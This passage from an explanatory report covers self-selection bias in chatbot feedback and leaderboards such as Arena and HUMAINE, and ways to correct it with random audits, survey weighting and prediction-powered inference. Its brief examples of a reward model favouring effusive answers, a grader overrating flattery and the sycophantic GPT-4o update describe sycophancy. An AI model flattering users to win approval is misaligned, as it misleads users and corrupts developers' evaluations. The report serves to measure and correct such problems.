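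The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level. Those months had few votes and only a few early models, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes mainly from 2024. The flat trend is also an average over many pairs, so it could hide changes in individual pairs.

A stable ranking can still be biased. If Arena's voters had always liked confident answers more than other people do, the stronger model's share could have stayed just as flat. The result shows that voters' relative preferences held steady on average, but it doesn't show that those preferences matched any wider population's.

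Changes in users' standards can mislead developers who track approval over time. If users come to expect more, a company that left its chatbot unchanged might see the thumbs-down rate climb and conclude that the model had deteriorated. A random sample of users wouldn't solve this problem, because users' standards really would have changed. Developers could also miss a real improvement. An average model in Arena's battles in August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, which would suggest no improvement.

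Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change in voters' strictness from battles that didn't involve that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could make a similar correction by keeping an unchanged older model in its tests. This would account for changes in voters' standards, but not for who chooses to vote.

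### Picking the best of 27 variants

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns selection by the companies that submit models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to Arena.

Private testing can inflate a score because every score includes some luck. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the one with the highest score, that variant probably had a lucky run of votes, and its score will overstate its quality.

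In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed how much this matters. It said that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it quickly disappears as new users vote on the released model.

An eleven-point error matters when the current leader is ahead by seven. But LMArena is right that new votes remove this kind of error. The lucky votes become a smaller share of the total, and new votes are no more likely to be lucky than unlucky.

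Fresh votes don't remove the bias from who chooses to vote, because they come from the same self-selected public. Suppose Arena's voters also like the model 11 points more than people in general would:

| Fresh votes after release | Error from choosing the luckiest variant | Error from who votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 points | 11 points |
| 3,000 | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| 27,000 | 1.1 points | 11 points |
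| 297,000 | 0.1 points | 11 points |

The middle column assumes that all the error comes from the first 3,000 votes and that the final score is roughly an average of old and new votes. The 11 points in the last column are invented because nobody knows the real figure.

The two kinds of selection can also reinforce each other. Meta's variants presumably differed, and a company that picks the highest scorer will tend to pick one that both got lucky and suits Arena's voters. Fresh votes would remove the advantage from luck, but not the advantage from suiting those voters. LMArena argues that any sizeable boost must come from a substantial improvement in the model, which is fair if "improvement" means that Arena's voters like it more. A company building a chatbot for hospital patients would need to know whether patients like it more too.

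#### Unequal appearances

Singh and colleagues also criticised the site for showing some companies' models more often than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest rate for the research institute Allen AI. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

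Weighting can remove the effect of unequal appearances on the scores, but companies whose models appear more often still learn more about what Arena's visitors ask and prefer. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human votes. That is a good reason not to expect the same gain on the live site, but the experiment suggests that a model can learn to do well on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

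Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing without announcement, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A model that stops appearing gets no new votes, so its score reflects the people and questions of an earlier period. Bradley–Terry can still compare it with a new model through shared opponents, but only by assuming that strengths measured at different times are on the same scale.

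Arena has adopted some of the proposed changes. It now publishes a list of retired models and marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it collects enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had also asked it to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants each company can test at once, for example at three. The April 2026 policy includes neither rule. All developers may test several variants, as capacity permits, and receive the results privately.

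### A recruited panel

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an attempt to rank models using a more balanced group of voters. The researchers, who work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models.

The project recruited people in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose their own topics, sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, and said which they preferred overall and on four qualities. The researchers estimated how preferences differed between groups and used post-stratification to match the results to census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 AI models under their statistical model.

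Model rankings varied most by age. The researchers measured how many places each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank, in either direction. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

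Some of that movement is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and could easily swap places. But noise should also have affected the rankings by politics and ethnicity, where the shifts were about half as large. The greater disagreement by age therefore seems real, at least among these participants.

Such differences matter when one age group is overrepresented. Suppose 55% of people under 35 prefer model X to model Y, but only 44% of people 35 and older do. On a website where 80% of the voters are under 35, X wins with 52.8% of the vote. In a population where 30% of people are under 35, it loses with 47.3%. Weighting votes by age would correct this, but the website would need to know its voters' ages.

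#### What payment and quotas can fix

Arena visitors can decide whether to vote after seeing the answers, but HUMAINE participants agreed beforehand to give a verdict. Their pay also depended on completing the task, so someone with a mild preference had nearly as much reason to respond as someone with a strong one. The researchers removed participants who repeatedly made little effort, but these were fewer than 1.6% of the total.

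The panel is still self-selected, because people choose whether to sign up to Prolific and which studies to join. Recruiting a set number of people from each group ensures that older people take part, but it doesn't make the older people on Prolific typical of their age group. A 70-year-old who does paid online studies may be much more comfortable with chatbots than her neighbours. Census weighting can't correct for that, just as weighting by race and education didn't correct the Household Pulse survey of vaccination.

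Prolific sells access to demographically balanced panels, so it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI companies need them. Arena likewise sells evaluations based on its own community. Neither fact makes the data wrong, and Petrova and colleagues have released theirs for others to check. But someone without a stake in either business could usefully test whether the recruited panel predicts the wider public's preferences better than Arena does.

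None of the studies discussed here compares the two rankings on the same models and dates. Khalaf and colleagues used votes from both projects, but to test a different way of choosing models within each one. Comparing the two rankings would not isolate the effect of who votes, because the questions people ask differ so much between the projects. About 26% of the Arena prompts in LMArena's 2025 data involved coding, while technical assistance of any kind accounted for only 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations.

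## Designs that restore valid inference

Neither Arena nor HUMAINE can show how its voters differ from the people who never took part. A chatbot developer, by contrast, has a log of every conversation, rated or not, and can sample from it at random. How a conversation went then no longer affects whether it enters the data.

### Grading a random sample

The simplest design is an audit. As each conversation ends, software gives it a random number, and the developer keeps the 400 with the smallest numbers. People then read each one and decide whether the chatbot gave the user what they needed.

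In the earlier example, with a million conversations and 80% satisfaction, 400 grades give a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.4/√400, or ±3.9 points. The 14,000 volunteered ratings missed the true rate by 22.9 points. At five minutes a conversation, the audit takes about 33 hours of work. Halving the margin takes four times as many grades, and a margin of ±1 point would take about 6,100.

An audit doesn't have to give every conversation the same chance, as long as the developer knows what each chance was. If conversation $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$ and receives the grade $y_i$, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the average over all $N$ conversations is

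$$\hat{\theta} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This is inverse-probability weighting again, but now the developer has set the probabilities and doesn't have to guess how users behave.

Suppose software flags 50,000 of the million conversations because the user seemed annoyed, and the developer draws 200 flagged conversations and 200 others. Each flagged conversation had a 1 in 250 chance of being drawn, so it counts for 250 conversations. Each of the others had a 1 in 4,750 chance and counts for 4,750. If graders approve 60 of the flagged conversations and 165 of the others, the estimated approval rate is (60 × 250 + 165 × 4,750)/1,000,000, or 79.9%. The unweighted rate, 225 out of 400, would be 56%.

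The overall margin widens to ±5.0 points, but the margin for the approval rate among flagged conversations narrows to about ±6 points. An ordinary sample of 400 would contain only about 20 flagged conversations, with a margin of about ±20 points.

The main weakness of an audit is that it relies on the grader's view instead of the user's. A grader can see that the bookkeeper's letter about her hospital bill is clear and polite, but not whether it left out the charge she cared about most. In the PRISM data, an AI judge tried to predict each participant's own rating from the conversation. Its scores correlated at only 0.40 with the ratings of individual responses, though Kawano and colleagues report 0.93 for averages across combinations of model and conversation type. Human graders might do better, but they would be working from the same text, and more grades would not correct any systematic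 error in their judgment of what users wanted.

Audits also require strangers to read private conversations. If a company lets users opt out, self-selection returns, because the audit then covers only those who didn't opt out.

### Daily samples at Pinterest

Pinterest has run a large audit of this kind every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit, which estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks the site's rules. User reports couldn't provide that estimate because many harms go unreported and some people seek out the content, so they don't complain about it. Confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured share.

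Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless pictures. Pinterest instead selects items with probability proportional to their views times a risk score from its safety software, then divides by that probability when it computes the estimate. In three policy areas, the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

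Relying too heavily on the score, however, makes estimates less precise. In a simulation, multiplying each item's chance of selection by its score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but multiplying by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the narrowed one. Items with low scores then have a tiny chance of selection, and the few that are selected receive very large weights.

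Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of these areas, enough to detect week-to-week relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. An AI model labels them for about 95% less than human review would cost. Its mistakes distort the estimate most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured rate will be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

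Dobi and colleagues can correct the reported share for false positives and missed cases if they know the false-positive rate and the detection rate. They subtract the false-positive rate from the reported share, then divide by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. For example, if the reported share is 0.19%, the detection rate is 90%, and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the corrected share is (0.19% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%. They estimate both rates by sending people a random subsample of the same daily items, because a convenient set of test cases might be easier or harder than what users see.

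A chatbot developer could use the same system to count invented citations or needless refusals. It works better for these than for measuring satisfaction, because someone other than the user can check whether a citation exists.

### Correcting a machine grader

AI models can also grade satisfaction cheaply. Kawano and colleagues paid about six dollars for scores on all 68,371 PRISM responses. Prediction-powered inference averages such machine grades over every conversation, then uses a random sample of human grades to remove the machine's average error. If $m_i$ is the machine's grade for conversation $i$ and $y_i$ is the human grade, the estimate is

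$$\hat{\theta} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\,(y_i - m_i),$$

where the second sum covers the $n$ randomly chosen conversations that people graded.

Suppose the machine approves 85% of the million conversations, and people grade a random sample of 400. In 30 of the 400, the machine approves an answer that the human grader rejects, and in six the reverse happens. Human approval in the sample is therefore 24/400, or 6 percentage points, lower than machine approval. Subtracting those 6 points from 85% gives an estimated human approval rate of 79% for all million conversations.

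The margin depends on how much the errors $y_i - m_i$ vary, not on how much the grades vary. The errors here have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.3/√400, or ±2.9 points. A plain audit would need roughly 750 human grades to reach the same margin. Without the correction, the machine's estimate would be off by about 6 points, however many conversations it graded.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2023, but Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that its formula is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. Those statisticians typically had census or administrative records on everyone, used the records to predict what they wanted to measure, and corrected the predictions with a random sample. In both versions, the estimate is valid however bad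 the predictions are, because the correction comes from a random sample.

Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise. If the machine's grades differed from the human graders' on 20% of conversations instead of 9%, and its approval rate were still 6 points too high, the margin would be ±4.3 points, compared with ±4.0 from ignoring the machine. A tuned version of the method avoids this by multiplying the machine's contribution by a number $\lambda$, which shrinks towards zero when the predictions are poor. Kawano and colleagues tested both versions on benchmark questions, using whether an earlier, weaker model had answered correctly to predict whether another model would. The typical error was 8.2 points with no predictions, about 10.5 with the untuned version and between 8.0 and 8.2 with the tuned one.

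#### Comparing two models

The method can rank two models in the wrong order if the developer applies the same correction to both. Suppose model A actually satisfies 80% of users and model B 78%, but B flatters people and the machine grader overrates flattery. The grader approves 86% of A's answers and 88% of B's, overestimating A by 6 points and B by 10. A developer who pools the human grades, with equal numbers for each model, will subtract 8 points from both. A then gets 78% and B gets 80%, which puts the worse model ahead.

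Mozer proves that the resulting bias equals the difference between the machine's average errors on the two groups, here 4 points, and that collecting more human grades doesn't reduce it, even though every human grade came from a random draw. Correcting each model with its own human grades removes the bias and gives 80% and 78%.

Correcting each model's score separately takes more human grades. With 400 per model, the margin of error on the difference is about ±4.1 points, too wide to detect a two-point gap. Narrowing it to ±2 would take about 1,700 per model. The developer also has to use the same version of the machine grader throughout, because an AI company may update its model without notice, which could change the grader's errors. The human grades used for the correction shouldn't also have trained the grader, unless the developer splits the data so that it never grades examples it was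 trained on.

#### Results on PRISM

Kawano and colleagues also tested the approach on the PRISM ratings, this time drawing 10% of them properly at random. They estimated average satisfaction for the same 63 combinations of model and conversation type, with about 108 ratings apiece, repeated the draw 100 times, and checked each estimate against the full data:

| Information added to the random ratings | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
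|---|---|
| None | 2.51 |
| AI judge's scores | 2.42 |
| Judge's scores and details of the conversation | 2.15 |
| The same, with smoothing | 1.53 |

The AI judge on its own helped about as much as 7% more ratings would have. Simple details, such as the response's length and whether the participant had chosen it over another, helped more. The largest gain came from smoothing, which pulls each combination's estimate towards what its traits predict, and pulls hardest where there are few ratings. Smoothing can bias the estimate for an unusual combination, so the researchers also devised a way to compare methods using only the sampled ratings.

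For all the methods, 94% to 96% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Intervals from the mildly biased sample described earlier, which came from the same dataset, missed it far more often. This is good evidence that drawing the sample at random matters more than the choice of method. But the experiment assumed that every sampled user had left a rating. If a company drew 6,837 conversations from its log, most would have no rating.

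### Why volunteered labels can't supply the correction

A developer might use thumbs data instead of the random human grades to save money. Suppose the machine approves 95% of the conversations that satisfied users and 45% of those that didn't. If 80% of all conversations satisfied users, the machine approves 85% overall, so the right correction is −5 points.

The developer, however, has only the 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down. The machine approves 7,600 of the thumbs-up conversations and 2,700 of the thumbs-down ones, or 73.6% of all rated conversations, while users approved 57.1%. The correction is therefore −16.4 points, which gives an estimate of 68.6% with a stated margin of only ±0.7 points. This estimate is closer to the truth than the raw 57.1%, but it is still 11.4 points too low.

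The reason follows from the identity for the selection correlation, with the machine's error in place of satisfaction. If $R$ is 1 for rated conversations and $f$ is the share of conversations with a rating, then

$$\text{error} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,\,Y-M)}{f},$$

where $Y$ is the user's verdict and $M$ the machine's. The correction works only if the machine's mistakes have the same average among rated and unrated conversations. Here the machine mostly errs by approving answers that disappointed people, and disappointed people are the ones who rate. Only a perfect grader, or one whose errors have nothing to do with who reacts, would escape the problem, and the ratings can't show whether a developer has one.

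### Asking users and going back to the silent

To learn what users themselves think, a developer has to ask them. Software can pick people at random and ask each of them directly, which an ordinary feedback button doesn't do. The developer then knows who didn't answer as well as who did. Asking by email can also reach people who have stopped using the product.

Most people will probably ignore the question, and the standard remedy comes from postal surveys. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004), a reprint of their 1946 article, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed mailing cheap questionnaires to a sample of people, then sending interviewers to a random sample of those who didn't reply. They also worked out how to reach a required precision at the lowest cost.

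Suppose a developer invites 1,000 random users to say whether their last conversation helped. Only 300 answer, and 60% of them are satisfied. The developer then picks 140 of the 700 silent users at random and makes a serious effort to reach them, with phone calls and a payment. All 140 answer, and 88% are satisfied. They stand for all 700, so the estimate is

$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 88\% = 79.6\%.$$

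Pooling all 440 answers without weights would give about 69%, because the people who answered at once would count too much. If each follow-up costs $20, the developer spends $2,800 instead of the $14,000 needed to follow up with everyone who didn't answer at first. The margin of error is about ±4.2 points, close to that of an audit with 400 grades, but here the verdicts come from the users themselves.

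Statistical agencies still follow up with random subsamples of nonrespondents. Statistics Canada did this by telephone in two rounds of its Canadian Social Survey, as Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) report in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*. Random selection matters because interviewers would otherwise spend their time on whoever was easiest to reach. In *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel discuss the same practice in business surveys, where some follow-up methods get more expensive with each attempt. They say that without a random subsample, it is debatable whether the small businesses that reply still form a probability sample.

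This design's weakness is that it assumes everyone in the follow-up will respond. If 40 of the 140 don't, they represent 200 of the original 1,000 users, so without further assumptions the satisfaction rate can only be narrowed to a 20-point range. People may also give higher ratings out of politeness when speaking to a caller than when clicking a button, which would raise the figure only for users who gave no feedback at first.

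Even so, incomplete answers to a random invitation usually do less damage than volunteered ratings. Suppose that after several reminders 58% of satisfied users and 68% of dissatisfied ones have answered. The developer will measure 77.3% satisfaction when the true figure is 80%. Inviting more people won't remove that 2.7-point error, but the error in the thumbs data was 22.9 points. The worst-case bounds are also narrower. With 60% of people answering, true satisfaction must lie between 46.4% and 86.4%, compared with between 0.8% and 99.4% for the thumbs data.

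### Randomising the incentive

A developer can offer payment to a random part of the sample to check whether extra effort to collect feedback changes who answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so if people's decision to answer were unrelated to their satisfaction, both groups would report the same satisfaction rate.

Suppose the developer invites two groups of 10,000 users, and 80% of each group are satisfied:

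| | No payment | $5 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who answer | 20% | 50% |
| Dissatisfied users who answer | 40% | 60% |
| Answers | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| Satisfaction among those who answer | 66.7% | 76.9% |

The developer can detect the self-selection from the ten-point gap, without any outside record of the truth. The developer can also calculate that 2,400 of the 2,800 extra answers drawn in by the money, or 85.7%, came from satisfied users. If the 4,800 people who stayed silent even for $5 resemble those who answered for the money, overall satisfaction is about 81%, close to the true 80%.

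Each step needs its own assumptions. The comparison between groups is valid only if the payment affects whether people answer but not what they say, a condition that *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) gives for methods of this kind. A user grateful for $5 might violate it by calling a mediocre answer helpful. The 85.7% figure also requires that the payment not deter anyone who would have answered for free. The final estimate of 81% depends on the strongest assumption, that people who can't be persuaded to answer are like those who were persuaded last.

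A Norwegian survey shows how badly that last assumption can fail. In spring 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to take an online survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. It randomly assigned them a chance of between zero and 10% of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% among people with no chance of winning and about 52% among those with the best chances. The agency could link everyone it invited to official records of earnings and employment, so Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, knew how people who didn't respond differed from those who did.

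People who took part because of the prize differed from non-participants even more than those who took part without one, so the bias grew as the response rate rose. Weighting by known traits did little to reduce the bias, and some common weighting methods made it worse.

Reminders shifted the mix of participants in the opposite direction from prizes. Dutz and colleagues think that some nonparticipants saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it, and that these two groups differed from participants in opposite ways. Existing correction methods gave very wide ranges or estimates far from the records. A new model that treated the two groups separately came closer to the records, but the researchers developed it after seeing the existing methods fail on the same survey.

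The assumption about honest answers held up well in Norway. For example, 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched the official records, and the match rate barely varied with the prize. Whether a chatbot helped is a matter of opinion, so developers have no such record to check answers against.

Incentives can also lower the average rating. When Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who had not yet reviewed their stay, more of them wrote reviews, but the ratings were lower on average. A developer can't know in advance whether a payment will raise or lower the average, which is a good reason to randomise who receives it instead of paying everyone.

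Even if the paid and unpaid groups report the same satisfaction, the ratings may not be representative. The test detects self-selection only when payment changes the response rate of satisfied users relative to that of dissatisfied users. If payment doubled both rates, the bias would remain and the experiment would find no difference.

### Combining a small random sample with a large selected one

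A developer with both 400 random grades and 14,000 volunteered ratings might want to pool them. Counting each one equally would give an estimate of about 58%, because the volunteered ratings outnumber the random grades 35 to 1. Meng argues that small, high-quality sources should get far more weight than their size suggests. In this case, if both sources measured the same thing, the combination with the lowest expected error would give the volunteered ratings less than 1% of the weight.

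Volunteered data are more useful for prediction. A developer can train a machine grader on millions of hearts and thumbs, use it to score every conversation, and correct its average error with the 400 random grades. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference is best for this because a predicted chance of a heart is on a very different scale from satisfaction. The margin of error shrinks if the reactions contain useful information, and the developer loses little if they don't. The estimate is valid in either case because its validity comes from the random sample.

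A small random sample can also help when nobody has a full list of the target population, as with Arena, which has no log of people who never visit. Kim and Wang propose asking a random sample of the population about their traits and whether they are in the large dataset. Arena could commission a survey asking AI users their age, language and occupation, and whether they had ever voted on the site. It could use the answers to estimate how the chance of being an Arena voter varies with those traits. If it also collected its voters' traits, it could then give more weight to votes from underrepresented groups.

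Kim and Wang also describe a version that models opinions as well as participation and remains accurate if either model is right. Both versions still assume that voters and non-voters with the same traits have the same preferences on average. They would correct for a shortage of older voters, but not for a taste for entertaining answers that makes people of any age more likely to vote.

### Checking a reward model

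Collecting grades from randomly chosen readers can also keep a reward model from training a chatbot to give worse answers. In the earlier example, each answer was shown a million times, and from the resulting feedback the reward model learned to prefer the effusive answer, which pleased 70% of readers, to the plain one, which pleased 90%. If the developer asked 200 random readers of each answer whether it had pleased them, and all of them replied, the plain answer would lead by about 20 points, with a margin of error of ±7.6 points, so 400 replies would be enough to correct the ranking learned from two million showings.

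A developer can't run that survey for every pair of answers, but can check whether higher scores generally mean better answers. Suppose people grade 200 random answers from each of three bands of the reward model's scores:

| Reward model's score | Answers that graders approve | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | ±6 points |
| Middle | 84% | ±5 points |
| High | 70% | ±6 points |

The reward model's scores rise with answer quality only up to a point, and the highest-scoring answers are worse than the middle ones. The developer can recalibrate the model by replacing each score with the approval rate for its band, so that training no longer pushes answers from the middle band into the top one. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar step for A/B tests, in which they use a random labelled sample to learn how risk scores correspond to labels, then apply that relationship to much larger logs.

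Recalibration can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one with the same score, so a developer may need separate tables for different topics or styles. A table also goes out of date once training changes how the chatbot writes, so the developer has to draw a fresh sample from the new model and grade it.

A simpler design is a veto. Before the test, the developer decides how large a drop in approval on random conversations will block a release, regardless of the volunteered feedback. The sample must be large enough to detect that drop reliably. For a two-point drop, the developer would need more than the 1,700 human grades per model that give a margin of ±2 points.

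The question graders are asked matters as much as the sample. Graders asked whether each answer was honest would have been more likely to object to the sycophantic GPT-4o update than a random sample of users asked how much they liked it. Even when conversations are selected at random, the developer still has to decide what makes one good.

### Where volunteered feedback is enough

Some uses of feedback don't involve estimating anything about users in general, so self-selection does them little harm. The most important of these is finding faults. If a user reports that the chatbot invented a court case, a developer can confirm the fault, fix it and add the example to the tests for the next version.

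Volunteers are often better than audits at finding rare faults. Suppose a dangerous error about drug doses occurs in ten of the million conversations. A random sample of 400 has only a 0.4% chance of including any of them. If three in ten affected users complain, the developer can expect three reports.

Feedback can also help a chatbot suit the person who gave it. A user who keeps marking down long answers may want shorter ones, and the chatbot can shorten its answers to that user without any claim about what others prefer.

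A sudden rise in complaints is also a useful warning, particularly just after a release. It might come from a real fault, a redesigned feedback button or a popular post telling people to complain. The developer can read the complaints to see what people say is wrong, then grade a random sample of conversations to estimate how often it happens.
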